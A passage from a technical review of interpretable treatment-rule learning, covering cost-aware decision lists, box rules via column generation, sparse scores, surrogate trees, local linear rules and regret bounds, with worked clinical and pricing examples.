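- If over 60, give drug A. Otherwise, if the biopsy is positive, give drug B. Otherwise, give drug C.
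- If 60 or under and the biopsy is positive, give drug B. Otherwise, if over 60, give drug A. Otherwise, give drug C.

If half of the patients are over 60, the first list requires a biopsy for only the other half. Zhang counts the second list as requiring a biopsy for everyone, although a doctor who checked age first could skip it for older patients. After the first algorithm finds a list, it searches for the cheapest list that leads to the same decisions.

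Lakkaraju and Rudin (2017), in *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Treatment Regimes*, will also give up some value to save money or spare patients discomfort. Their method maximises

$$\lambda_1 \hat V(\pi) - \lambda_2\,(\text{average cost of tests}) - \lambda_3\,(\text{average cost of treatment})$$

An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes* (2016), applies the method to the records of 60,048 asthma patients, who received either quick-relief drugs or long-term controller drugs. Lakkaraju and Rudin assigned costs according to inconvenience: 1 for asking about a symptom, 4 for spirometry (a breathing test), and 6 for a methacholine test, in which the patient inhales a substance that can narrow the airways. They set the cost of quick-relief drugs at 10 and of controller drugs at 15.

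Lakkaraju and Rudin's algorithm builds the clauses of a decision list from combinations of characteristics that are common in the records. It makes 50,000 passes through the possible lists, favouring openings that have led to good lists but sometimes trying others. For each unfinished list, it calculates an upper limit on the score by assuming that every remaining patient gets the best treatment at no further cost. If a complete list already beats that limit, the algorithm abandons the unfinished one. Lakkaraju and Rudin proved that finding the best list is NP-hard, and a search that stops after a fixed number of passes may miss it.

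In the resulting list, every patient needs spirometry, but only about 8% need the methacholine test, because it appears in the last clause before the default. Lakkaraju and Rudin also ran the method without some of the cost terms. The outcome score ranges from 0, for an attack within two weeks, to 100, for at least four months without one.

| Costs included | Outcome score | Test cost | Treatment cost | Lines in the list |
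|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and treatments | 74.4 | 13.9 | 11.8 | 6 |
| Tests only | 77.4 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 7 |
| Treatments only | 78.3 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 9 |
| None | 79.4 | 18.3 | 12.9 | 9 |

Including both costs cut the cost of tests by about a quarter and shortened the list by three lines, but lowered the outcome score by five points. Whether that is worth it depends on the chosen costs and weights. The outcome scores are also partly predictions, because Lakkaraju and Rudin used a linear regression to estimate outcomes for patients whose actual treatment differed from the list's recommendation. Errors in the regression therefore affect the comparison.

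### Choosing among 2ⁿ boxes

The order of the clauses in a box rule doesn't matter, so an algorithm can choose all the clauses together. Tschernutter and colleagues do this for two treatments, representing each clause as a box with an interval for every characteristic.

There are infinitely many possible boxes, but many of them contain the same patients. Shrinking a box until its sides touch the outermost patients inside it doesn't change which patients it contains, so an analyst only needs to consider the smallest box around each possible group of patients. With n patients there are about 2ⁿ groups, which for the 1,056 patients in the HIV data is a number with 318 digits. Many groups share the same smallest box, however. Five of the 12 characteristics in these data are continuous and seven are yes-or-no, so there are at most about 10³² different boxes, which is still far too many to list.

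Tschernutter and colleagues write the choice as an integer program. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the rule uses box j and 0 if it does not, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the rule treats patient i. In terms of the doubly robust score, the program maximises the total score of the treated patients,

$$\max_{s,z}\;\sum_i \hat\Gamma_i\, z_i$$

subject to

$$z_i \le \sum_{j:\,X_i\in \text{box}_j} s_j \;\;\text{if } \hat\Gamma_i>0, \qquad z_i \ge s_j \;\text{ for every box } j \text{ containing } X_i \;\;\text{if } \hat\Gamma_i<0, \qquad \sum_j s_j\le M$$

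Under these constraints, a patient with a positive score counts as treated only if a chosen box contains them, and a patient with a negative score counts as treated if any chosen box does. Without the constraints, the program would count everyone with a positive score as treated. M is the maximum number of boxes. For the eight patients in the tree example, M = 1 gives a total of 6, with one box around the older patients with severe symptoms. M = 2 adds a box around the younger patients with mild symptoms and raises the total to 9, the maximum.

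The full program has a variable for every box, which is too many to write out for a real trial. Column generation starts with a few boxes and adds others as they become useful. The algorithm first solves an easier version that allows fractions of a box. The solution gives each patient a value, which is positive if another box should include the patient and negative if it should leave them out. It also gives a penalty for using one of the M places. The algorithm then searches for a new box whose patients' values add up to more than the penalty. For example, if the penalty is 2, a box around patients with values of 3, 2 and −1 is worth adding because the values add up to 4. When no such box exists, the solution is the best for the easier version, even though the algorithm has never listed most of the boxes.

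That solution may still use half of one box and half of another, and no doctor could follow such a rule. The algorithm then branches on the largest partly used box, solving the problem once with that box in the rule and once without it. The value of each fractional solution is an upper bound on what whole boxes can achieve in that branch. If the bound is no better than the best rule found so far, the algorithm drops the branch.

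If this procedure runs to completion, it finds the rule with the best estimated value among all rules with at most M boxes. Tschernutter and colleagues stopped it after 50 rounds of branching in their experiments, so the HIV rule they showed to practitioners may not be the best five-box rule.

The search for a new box is NP-hard, but with about 1,000 patients it always finished within the 180-second limit. Tschernutter and colleagues suggest that this may be because many of the prices are zero. They consider the method suitable for about 1,000 patients and fewer than 15 characteristics, which they regard as typical of clinical practice. The HIV data fit that description, but the heart-failure study has more patients and more characteristics.

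### How many boxes to allow

Clinicians can set M to the number of clauses they are willing to read. If they prefer a penalty per clause, they can set M to a high limit such as 100 and let the penalty determine the number of boxes. Suppose the best rules with one, two and three boxes would raise the average CD4 count by these amounts:

| Boxes | Average rise | Minus 25 per box | Minus 5 per box |
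|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15 | 35 |
| 2 | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 5 | 65 |

At 25 cells per clause, the method chooses two boxes because the third adds only 10 cells, while at 5 it chooses three. A doctor can judge whether 10 cells are worth another clause without knowing the algorithm.

Listing the patients who should not get the treatment can also make a rule shorter. If a treatment helps everyone except the patients inside one box, a rule that lists whom to treat needs a box for each side of the excluded one, which is 24 boxes with 12 continuous characteristics. A rule that lists whom not to treat needs only one. Tschernutter and colleagues suggest trying both kinds of rule.

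A box rule can be much more compact than the equivalent tree. Checking whether a patient is inside a box can take a tree two splits per characteristic, one for each end of the interval, or 24 splits for 12 characteristics. A patient who fails the last split may still belong in the next box, which can take another 24, so five boxes can require a tree of depth 120. Yes-or-no characteristics need only one split each, which lowers the maximum depth for the HIV data to 85. The printed HIV rule leaves out many characteristics and would need a depth of at most 53.

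### What the approximation theorem promises

Tschernutter and colleagues proved a universal approximation theorem for box rules. Take any treatment rule π*, however complicated (it only has to be measurable, a technical condition that any practical rule meets). For every tolerance ε and every δ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size and a number of boxes M such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some box rule π satisfies

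$$\lVert \pi^* - \pi\rVert_p<\epsilon$$

The two rules differ only in a small part of the space of possible characteristics. The result is probabilistic because the sides of the boxes must lie at the values of actual patients, and a sample may have nobody near the right place.

The theorem does not specify how large M must be. Suppose that two characteristics are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best rule treats patients for whom they add up to less than 1. A score expresses this rule in one line, but boxes have to approximate its diagonal boundary with a staircase. One box gets the treatment wrong for a sixth of patients, five for about 4.5%, and it takes about 25 to bring the error below 1%. If the best rule depends on the sum of 12 characteristics, halving the error takes roughly 2,000 times as many boxes, which makes the rule too long to read in practice.

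The theorem guarantees that a good rule exists, but not that the algorithm will find one. Tschernutter and colleagues acknowledge that trees have the same property if they are deep enough, but argue that the usual greedy training keeps trees from making full use of this flexibility.

### Eligibility scores and additive models

Eligibility scores are the easiest of these rules to learn. With the hinge loss, standard software can handle many more patients and characteristics than the box method can.

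A score can be the best rule even when the effect of treatment is not linear, because it only has to separate the patients who should be treated from those who shouldn't. Suppose a treatment's effect is s² − 25 for a patient with severity s between 0 and 10. The effect crosses zero only once, at s = 5, so the best rule is to treat patients with severity above 5.

A score that uses 50 characteristics is hard to read, so analysts often add a penalty that sets some of the weights to exactly zero. The usual choice is the LASSO, which charges every weight at the same rate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating optimal interpretable individualized treatment regimes from a classification perspective*, use the adaptive LASSO, which divides the charge on each weight by its size in an initial fit:

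$$\lambda\sum_j \frac{|w_j|}{|\hat w_j^{\,\text{initial}}|^{\gamma}}$$

With γ = 1, a characteristic with an initial weight of 0.1 is penalized 20 times as heavily per unit of weight as one with an initial weight of 2, so weak characteristics tend to drop out while strong ones keep most of their weight. In simulations, this version selected the right characteristics more often than the other penalties tested. The method was also applied to records of migraine patients.

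A positive weight in a treatment score means that a higher value of the characteristic pushes the recommendation towards treatment. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that, unlike a weight in a logistic regression, it does not show how the characteristic changes the odds of an outcome. Doubling every weight and the threshold changes nobody's treatment. The size of a weight also depends on its units, so a larger weight per year of age than per kilogram does not show that age matters more.

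An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$, so it can represent, for example, a treatment that suits middle-aged patients but neither younger nor older ones. A doctor can look at each curve separately. But additive models share the main weakness of scores, which is that they miss interactions unless the analyst builds them in.

In the four-group example, the two groups that benefit (young patients without kidney disease and old patients with it) each need a positive total to be treated. Together, their totals contain one contribution each from being young, being old, having kidney disease and not having it. The totals of the other two groups contain the same four contributions, so they have the same positive sum, and at least one of them must be positive. Whatever curves the model uses, it will therefore recommend treatment for at least one group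 that should not be treated.

Adding a term for the combination fixes this. For example, the score could give 1 point for being young, 1 point for kidney disease and −2 points for having both, with treatment recommended at 1 point or more. All four groups then get the right treatment, but someone has to include the term. Twelve characteristics have 66 pairs, and the 200 measurements in the heart-failure study have 19,900. The LASSO can select among them, but a score with a dozen combinations is no longer easy to read.

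### Rule sets from 2025 and 2026

Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, learns rules with the same OR-of-ANDs form as box rules, but uses them to find groups that are both large and strongly affected. The method starts with an estimated effect for each person. Its objective multiplies a measure of the group's estimated effect by the group's share of the population raised to a power α. When α = 0, group size has no effect on the objective, and larger values favour larger groups. Varying α gives the analyst a series of rules to choose from.

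A group with a large average effect isn't always the best group to treat. Treating a group that makes up 10% of patients and gains an average of 10 percentage points in survival saves one life per hundred patients overall, while treating a group that makes up 60% and gains an average of 4 points saves 2.4. Treating only the smaller group makes sense if doses are scarce or side effects are serious.

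Chiu's search uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a rule, such as adding a clause or replacing a condition. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a change that lowers the objective by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T falls during the search. A loss of 0.1 has a 37% chance of acceptance when T is 0.1, but almost none when T is 0.01. Early on, the search can therefore escape from a mediocre rule that no single change would improve. Unlike the box method, it cannot prove that it has found the best rule.

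Chiu argues that limiting the depth of a tree is a poor way to keep it readable. For example, the rule "treat if (severe AND under 60 AND diabetic) OR (severe AND under 60 AND a smoker)" has two clauses of three conditions each, but a tree needs depth four to express it. If an analyst allows depth four, the search may return a tree with 16 leaves. A limit on the number of leaves would mostly solve this problem, since the tree for this rule has only five.

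Chiu tried the method on 7,830 participants in a randomised study of Job Corps, an American job training programme for young people. The estimated effects on earnings were similar in the data used to search for rules and in the held-out data. However, Chiu estimated each person's effect before splitting the data, so the held-out people may have influenced the rules. Chiu also says instability is a major problem for rule-based methods, because small changes in the data can produce quite different rules. A clinician who had checked the old rules would then have to check the new ones from scratch.

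Rule ensembles combine features of rule sets and scores. They give each short rule a weight and add up the weights of the rules a patient matches. *Causal rule ensemble approach for multi-arm data* (2025) extends them to more than two treatments.

*Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* (2026) proposes a readable rule for each patient instead of a single rule for everyone. The method fits a flexible model, generates artificial patients who resemble a given patient, and uses them to learn a simple rule that approximates the model for patients of that kind. The paper applies it to managing the side effects of breast cancer treatment. Like any explanation specific to one patient, the rule doesn't show whom else the system would treat.

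## Simplifying a flexible model after training

Researchers can train a flexible model first and then fit a simple rule that approximates it, instead of searching only among readable rules. For example, a surrogate tree is a shallow tree that predicts the model's output from the patient's characteristics.

### Depth-three trees for heart failure

In *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, Santana, Katayama and colleagues (2026) fitted surrogate trees to data from four randomised trials. The patients had heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF), in which the heart still pumps out a roughly normal share of its blood with each beat. For each trial, the researchers first predicted how patients' symptoms or fitness would change, allowing only for an average effect of the drug. They then used the errors in these predictions to estimate how much each characteristic raises or lowers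 a patient's benefit from the drug. The resulting model is a weighted sum, so it is not a black box, but its dozens of weights make it hard to turn into clinical decisions.

They therefore grew a depth-three tree for each trial to predict the gains the model had estimated, requiring every leaf to contain at least 5% of the patients.

| Drug | Patients | First question in the tree | R² with the model | Same high or low group |
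|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone | 1,536 | Diabetes? | 0.67 | 78.8% |
| Isosorbide mononitrate | 215 | On insulin? | 0.64 | 82.3% |
| Inorganic nitrite | 196 | Blood urea nitrogen above 37.5 mg/dL? | 0.59 | 77.6% |
| Sildenafil | 191 | Oedema (text) or diabetes (figure) | 0.54 | 80.6% |

An R² of 0.67 means the tree reproduces about two-thirds of the variation in the model's predictions. The last column shows how often the tree and the model agree on whether a patient's predicted gain is high or low. They disagree for about a fifth of patients, or roughly 326 people in the spironolactone trial. Santana and colleagues appear to have measured the match on the same patients they used to grow the trees, so the match would probably be worse for new patients.

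A close match with the model would not show that the tree helps patients. The researchers compared the model's groups with actual outcomes. On a questionnaire about symptoms and daily life, patients in the high group did 2.4 points better on spironolactone than on placebo, and those in the low group did 4.8 points worse. But they report no such comparison for the tree's groups.

The first question in the spironolactone tree, whether the patient has diabetes, is the only one that affects the treatment rule. The tree predicts a benefit for patients without diabetes and harm for patients with it, and the other questions change only the size of the predicted benefit or harm.

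### Copying the model or maximising value

Suppose that a drug would raise a health score by 0.01 in 80 of 100 patients and lower it by 0.10 in the other 20. A flexible rule correctly treats only the 80. Now suppose that a ward needs a single instruction for all 100 patients.

| Instruction | Agreement with the flexible rule | Total change in health score |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 80% | 80 × 0.01 − 20 × 0.10 = −1.2 |
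| Treat no one | 20% | 0 |

An algorithm that copies the majority of the flexible rule's decisions would treat everyone, which is the worse choice. It counts every patient equally, but a wrong decision harms each of the 20 patients ten times as much as each of the 80. Weighted classification avoids this mistake because it weights each patient by the size of the gain or loss.

Copying the estimated effects instead of the decisions also works here. The average effect is −0.012, so a tree with a single leaf would correctly treat no one. Santana and colleagues' trees copy effects in this way. But a tree that predicts effects may still ask the wrong questions, even if the estimates are perfect. Take another 100 patients, with these effects on survival in percentage points:

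| | No kidney disease | Kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Severe symptoms | 45 patients, +12 | 5 patients, +2 |
| Mild symptoms | 45 patients, +2 | 5 patients, −8 |

If the tree can split only once, severity is the better predictor of the effect. The average effect is +11 with severe symptoms and +1 with mild ones. Because both are positive, the tree recommends treating everyone, which saves 6.0 lives. A tree chosen to save the most lives would split on kidney disease instead, because the average effect is −3 in patients who have it. Treating only the other 90 patients saves 6.3 lives. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) compares this to the difference between estimating a probability and classifying, where a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

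*Model Distillation for Revenue Optimization* (Biggs, Sun and Ettl, 2020) gives an example from pricing. Half of a shop's customers will pay up to 10 and half up to 12, and the shop can set only one price. Averaging the two ideal prices gives 11, which loses the first half of the customers and earns 5.5 per customer. A price of 10 keeps all the customers and earns 10 per customer.

Biggs and colleagues also simulated a market in which the best possible revenue was 3.49 per item. When they fitted trees to a flexible model's predictions of demand and then chose prices from the trees, a tree of depth three earned 2.44 and a tree of depth ten earned only 3.04. When they instead used the same kind of model to choose splits that maximised revenue, a tree of depth three earned about 3.4. Such trees often earned slightly more than the flexible model itself, which Biggs and colleagues attribute to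 less overfitting.

The flexible model produces the estimates and the tree assigns the treatment, as with treatment trees that use doubly robust scores. *Constrained Prescriptive Trees via Column Generation* (2022) separates these two steps in the same way.

### Less noise, but sometimes false subgroups

Individual patients' scores are very noisy, which is a reason to fit the tree to estimated effects instead. Huang, Tang and Kenney (2025), in *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, show that a good flexible model smooths out much of this noise before the tree is fitted. They compare such a tree with one fitted to each patient's true gain, which nobody can observe and varies even among patients with identical characteristics. Under their simplifying assumptions, if the model's errors have half the variance of true gains among such patients, the cut-off of the tree fitted to estimated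 effects has about 90% less variance than that of the other tree.

They also proved that a greedy tree will find the right subgroups given enough data, if at every step some relevant question reduces the prediction error more than any irrelevant one. The earlier example with age, severity and diabetes violates this condition.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to the same 1,056 HIV patients used for the box rule, but with a different outcome, which was whether patients avoided AIDS, death and a halving of their CD4 count. They grew the tree on half of the patients and estimated the effect in each leaf from the other half. Only patients with a CD8 count below 810 who weighed less than 70.9 kg appeared not to benefit from the combination.

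However, the method can find subgroups where there may be none. Kuriabov, Tong and Li (2026), in *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference*, applied it to all 2,139 patients in the trial, comparing the change in CD4 count on zidovudine alone with the change on the other three treatments combined. Across 50 random splits of the data, the trees averaged about 11 leaves and never had fewer than five, and the first question varied between splits. Yet a standard test of all 12 characteristics together found no sign that any of them altered the treatment effect (p = 0.44).

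Their own method found no subgroups in any of the 50 splits. This doesn't prove that everyone benefits equally, because in simulations with these patients the method began to detect a subgroup only when the difference in effect was twice the average effect. Nor does the result refute Huang and colleagues' tree, because the outcome and comparison were different. A false split does no direct harm if both sides get the same treatment, but it may lead a doctor who reads the tree to believe in a difference that isn't real.

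### A separate linear rule for each patient

A shallow tree has to imitate the model for everyone at once. *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* instead imitates it only in the neighbourhood of one patient, in four steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict the outcome from a patient's characteristics and treatment.
2. Create simulated neighbours of the patient. A second network compresses the patient's characteristics into a few numbers, adds random noise to them, and expands them again into a complete set of characteristics. A coin toss decides each neighbour's treatment.
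3. Use the first network to predict every neighbour's outcome.
4. Fit several linear models, called experts, to these predictions, along with a network that assigns each neighbour to one expert. The expert assigned to the real patient becomes that patient's rule.

The compression in the second step keeps the neighbours realistic. LIME, an older, widely used method, changes each characteristic separately, so it can create patients whose test results would never occur together. It also fits one linear model, which works badly if the neighbours include patients who respond in opposite ways.

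Each expert has the form

$$\hat Y \approx \beta_1^\top H_0 + \big(\beta_2^\top H_1\big)\,T$$

where $H_0$ contains the characteristics that affect the outcome under either treatment and $H_1$ those that change the effect of treatment. The second bracket is the predicted gain, so if higher outcomes are better, the rule treats the patient when the bracket is positive.

In simulations with four kinds of patients, each with its own linear treatment effect, the local rules chose the right treatment for more than 99% of patients. The neural network did about equally well, while LIME was right for about 88%. The simulated data suited the method because each kind of patient needed the sort of rule an expert can represent. When the researchers added a curved term that the experts could not represent, the local rules were still right for more than 98% of patients.

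They then used the records of 1,819 women with breast cancer who took either tamoxifen or an aromatase inhibitor. Both are hormone treatments that can damage the liver. The outcome was the change in AST, a liver enzyme whose level in the blood rises when liver cells are damaged. These are the estimated average falls in AST among 454 held-out women:

| Rule | Women given an aromatase inhibitor | Average fall in AST (U/L) |
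|---|---|---|
| Local rules | 28 | 2.92 |
| Neural network | 30 | 2.80 |
| Tamoxifen for everyone | 0 | 2.73 |
| LIME | 30 | 2.41 |

The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the differences are probably too small to mean much. The estimates use propensity weighting, so a woman contributes the same amount to the estimates for two rules that recommend the same drug for her. The entire difference of 0.19 between the local rules and "tamoxifen for everyone" therefore comes from the only 28 women for whom they recommend different drugs. About a quarter of the women in the study took tamoxifen, so perhaps seven of the 28 did. The local rules also did better than the network they imitate, which is odd because a perfect imitation would have had the same value.

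### What a clinician can check when every rule is different

Suppose a patient's predicted gain from a drug is 0.8 − 2 × bilirubin + 0.5 × creatinine, where both are blood test results in mg/dL. With a bilirubin of 0.5 and a creatinine of 0.8, the gain is 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.4 = 0.2, and the rule recommends the drug. The doctor can see that the recommendation would change if bilirubin rose above 0.6, and can ask whether higher bilirubin should count against this drug. This reasoning works only for small changes, because the linear rule may not match the network for a patient with very different test results.

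A doctor can also object to the variables a rule uses. In the breast cancer data, race and marital status had relatively large weights in one woman's rule, while laboratory results mattered most in another's. Creatinine had a positive weight in one of these rules and a negative weight in the other. Such a reversal may be real. The paper cites a study in which women who broke down tamoxifen unusually slowly or unusually fast had a higher risk of dying from breast cancer. But a doctor cannot tell from one patient's rule whether the reversal is real or the network is wrong.

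Each of the 454 women could have a different rule, and the next patient's rule doesn't exist until the software creates it, so an auditor would still have to examine the network. A single tree would apply to everyone, so a committee could check it just once.

### Whether the explanation matches the model

Rudin's objection that a post hoc explanation may misdescribe its model also applies to surrogates. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) cites work in which a surrogate pointed in the wrong direction for some cases even in a trivial problem. *B-SLIM* (2026) adds that fitting a surrogate to estimated treatment effects requires a second round of modelling and estimation, which can introduce errors.

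Fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches a model. For the breast cancer data, the local rules' predictions differed from the network's by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.54 for LIME. But an average can hide seriously poor fidelity in a subgroup. If a tenth of patients are over 75 and a surrogate agrees with the model for 95% of patients, it could still disagree with the model for half of those over 75.

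Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose testing an explanation directly by trying to rebuild the model's predictions from it alone. They tested four common types of explanation on 13 real datasets and found that the best type depended on how strongly the characteristics were related to one another. They also damaged explanations on purpose to test existing quality measures. Some measures gave the damaged explanations better ratings than the intact ones.

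Even high fidelity doesn't determine which explanation is right. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) notes that several simple models may imitate a complex one equally well near the same patient, and it is hard to say which gives the most meaningful explanation.

### Using the surrogate in place of the model

Usually, the flexible model continues to make the predictions and the surrogate only explains them, as *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes. A hospital could instead discard the flexible model and treat patients according to the surrogate tree. Doctors would then read the actual rule they use, rather than a possibly inaccurate description of a hidden model. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) notes that a tree can work on its own once it has learned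 from the flexible model.

The surrogate may also need less information. Biggs and colleagues trained a flexible model on 65 characteristics of airline tickets, but the trees that set the prices used only six.

Once the tree makes the decisions, its own value on held-out data matters and its fidelity to the old model no longer does. Santana and colleagues say that their trees are not meant to replace the model, yet they also describe the trees as rules that doctors could apply at the bedside. A doctor who did so would be replacing the model with a tree whose value nobody has tested. A hospital that intends to use a tree from the beginning has little reason to choose one for its resemblance to the model rather than for its value.

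A hospital can use each patient's local linear rule to decide that patient's treatment, so the rule accurately explains the decision. But the hospital still needs the network to produce a rule for each new patient.

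## Why a restricted class costs little or much

A readable rule can fall short of the best of all rules for three reasons. The best rule may be too complicated for the class. The class may contain a good rule, but noise in the data makes a worse one look better. Or the search program may stop before it finds the rule with the highest estimated value. Write $\pi_\Pi$ for the rule in the class with the highest true value, $\pi_{\text{data}}$ for the one with the highest estimated value, and $\hat\pi$ for the rule that the program returns:

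$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_\Pi)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{V(\pi_\Pi) - V(\pi_{\text{data}})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{V(\pi_{\text{data}}) - V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{incomplete search}}$$

The earlier two-part formula counted the last two terms together as estimation error.

Approximation error depends only on the class of rules and on how the treatment works, so more patients or a faster computer will not reduce it. Its size depends on how many patients get the wrong treatment and how much they lose as a result.

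Estimation error comes largely from the noise in patients' scores. In the earlier example of 200 identical patients, the treatment effect was 0.1, but the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.14. In a new sample of 200 such patients, the average score would have the wrong sign about one time in nine. A more complicated rule makes more decisions, each based on fewer patients. If a tree divided the 200 among four leaves of 50, each leaf would get the wrong treatment more than a quarter of the time.

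An incomplete search can raise regret even when the class contains the best of all rules. In one simulation by Tschernutter and colleagues, two boxes were enough to express that rule, yet box rules had higher regret than decision lists. They attribute this to the search for box rules, which they stopped after 50 rounds, whereas the program for lists tried every possible clause. The search term can also be negative, because a program that stops early may by chance return a rule with a higher true value than $\pi_{\text{data}}$.

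### How regret shrinks with more patients

To bound the estimation error, researchers need a measure of how complicated a class is. The usual one is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of patients for whom the class can produce every possible pattern of treatments. A class with a larger VC dimension can more easily fit a chance pattern. Rules of the form "treat everyone over age c" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can treat or not treat any single patient but cannot treat a 40-year-old and leave a 70-year-old untreated. With 12 continuous characteristics, eligibility scores have a VC dimension of 13 and single boxes have a VC dimension of 24.

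For trees, Athey and Wager derive a complexity bound that slightly more than doubles with each extra level. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of characteristics, so going from 10 to 100 characteristics adds much less than another level or two would. For neural networks, *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (Ai, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses a bound that grows roughly with the square of width times depth.

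The standard guarantee has the form

$$E\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\Big] \le C\sqrt{\frac{S\cdot \mathrm{VC}(\Pi)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of patients, C is a constant and S measures the noise in the scores. Four times as many patients halve the bound. When treatment effects are small, S is the average of $\sigma^2(x)/[e(x)(1-e(x))]$, where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the outcome among similar patients. If doctors treat 10% of patients instead of half, S is 2.8 times as large, and it takes 2.8 times as many patients to get the same bound.

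Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) proved in *Who Should Be Treated?* that regret shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$ when researchers know the propensities, as they do in a trial. With hospital records, the bound for their method generally shrinks more slowly, at a rate that depends on how quickly the estimated propensities improve. Athey and Wager restored the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate by using doubly robust scores. Their guarantee requires overlap, no unmeasured confounding in the standard setting, and outcome and propensity models that improve fast enough as the data grow. It is enough, for example, for the typical error of each model to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, a much slower rate than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

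Zhou, Athey and Wager (2023) extended this work to more than two treatments in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*. Most earlier methods relied on coding the two options as +1 and −1, and it was unclear what should replace this coding for three drugs. Their method achieves the best possible worst-case rate.

Athey and Wager also proved that no method can improve on the two-treatment bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case, which arises when treatment effects are about as large as the statistical noise. If the effects are much larger, it soon becomes clear whom to treat, and regret shrinks faster. Nobody can tell whom to treat when the effects are much smaller, but a wrong decision then makes little difference.

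All these guarantees measure regret against the best rule in the class, so they don't include the loss from choosing a simple class, such as the five lives per hundred patients in the introductory example with age and kidney disease.

When patients' characteristics are continuous, the best achievable worst-case regret does not fall at all as the sample grows if researchers neither restrict the rules nor make stronger assumptions about how outcomes vary with the characteristics. Tetenov cites this result, by Stoye, in slides for *Treatment choice with many covariate values* (2017). However many patients researchers enrol, the next one may have a combination of values that nobody in the data had.

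### When more data favour the flexible class

An illustrative calculation shows how the number of patients can determine which class has the better guarantee. Suppose that a simple class has complexity 10 and an approximation error of 0.5 points, while a flexible class has complexity 200 and no approximation error. Let the bound on estimation error be 10 points times the square root of complexity over n, and assume that both searches are complete. The bounds on regret against the best of all rules are then:

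| Patients | Simple class | Flexible class |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 4.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| 48,000 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 200,000 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

The simple class has the smaller regret bound below about 48,000 patients. This threshold is very sensitive to the approximation error. It is about 12,000 patients if the error is 1 point and about 193,000 if the error is 0.25 points. Both rules may have much less regret than their bounds, and the flexible one could overtake the simple one at a very different sample size, so a hospital can't use such a calculation to choose a class.

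In practice, researchers compare estimated values. Athey and Wager did this with data on 19,170 people from GAIN, a Californian programme that offered welfare recipients education and help with finding work. The outcome was income, minus a cost for each place on the programme. Their measure of improvement over random assignment was 0.098 for a tree of depth two, 0.065 for a tree of depth one, and 0.095 for an unrestricted rule based on a causal forest, a flexible model of the CATE. Restricting the rule to a depth-two tree seems to have reduced its value little here, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.026. The forest's rule also has estimation error, so the similar results don't show that the tree's approximation error is close to zero.

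### Four characteristics that matter only together

Restricting rules to a simple class can also eliminate the entire possible gain. Suppose that four laboratory values, each measured from its average, are independent and symmetric about zero. The treatment effect is +1 if their product is positive and −1 if it is negative. The best rule treats the half of patients with a positive product, so its value is 1/2 higher than that of treating nobody.

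A tree of depth three tests at most three of each patient's values. Among the patients in any leaf, a value that the tree has not tested is still equally likely to be positive or negative, and so is the product. The average effect in every leaf is therefore zero, whichever values and cut-offs the tree uses. Every tree of depth three or less has the same value as treating nobody, and its regret is 1/2 against the best of all rules and zero against the best tree of depth three.

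One more level brings the regret to zero. A tree of depth four can split on whether each value is above zero, which gives 16 leaves, and treat the patients in the eight leaves where the product is positive. Eight boxes, one for each of these leaves, also give zero regret, and they have the advantage of being useful even when only some are kept. A clinician willing to read only five clauses can keep five boxes and get five-eighths of the possible gain, whereas the first three levels of the tree gain nothing.

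With d characteristics instead of four, the best rule needs $2^{d-1}$ boxes. A box that extends to both sides of zero on any characteristic includes some patients who should be treated and some who should not, so each box can cover only one combination of signs. Ten characteristics require 512 boxes, or a tree with 1,024 leaves. Yet the rule is easy to state in words, since it treats a patient if an even number of the values are below average. It is unreadable as a tree or a set of boxes only because those forms have no short way to express "an even number".

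Tschernutter and colleagues use the four-way design in a simulation. It is an extreme case, because knowing only one, two or three of the values doesn't help predict who benefits. In real patients, a characteristic that matters in combination with others will often have some effect on its own, so a shallow tree could capture part of the gain.

Finding the best rule may take a lot of data even when the class contains it. Athey and Wager simulated a treatment whose effect was +1/2 or −1/2, depending on the sign of the product of two of ten characteristics. A tree of depth two can express the best rule exactly, but the learned trees began to have the right splits consistently only somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 patients. When the effect instead changed gradually with the two characteristics, regret fell smoothly as the sample grew. Some of the failures in smaller samples may come from incomplete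 search, since the program they used improves trees by random changes and does not check every possible tree.

### The sampling bound for box rules

Tschernutter and colleagues give a sampling guarantee for box rules, but the theorem behind it does not support the stated rate. The theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random coin flips:

$$R_n(\Pi) = \frac{1}{n}\,E\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_i \sigma_i\,\pi(X_i)\Big]$$

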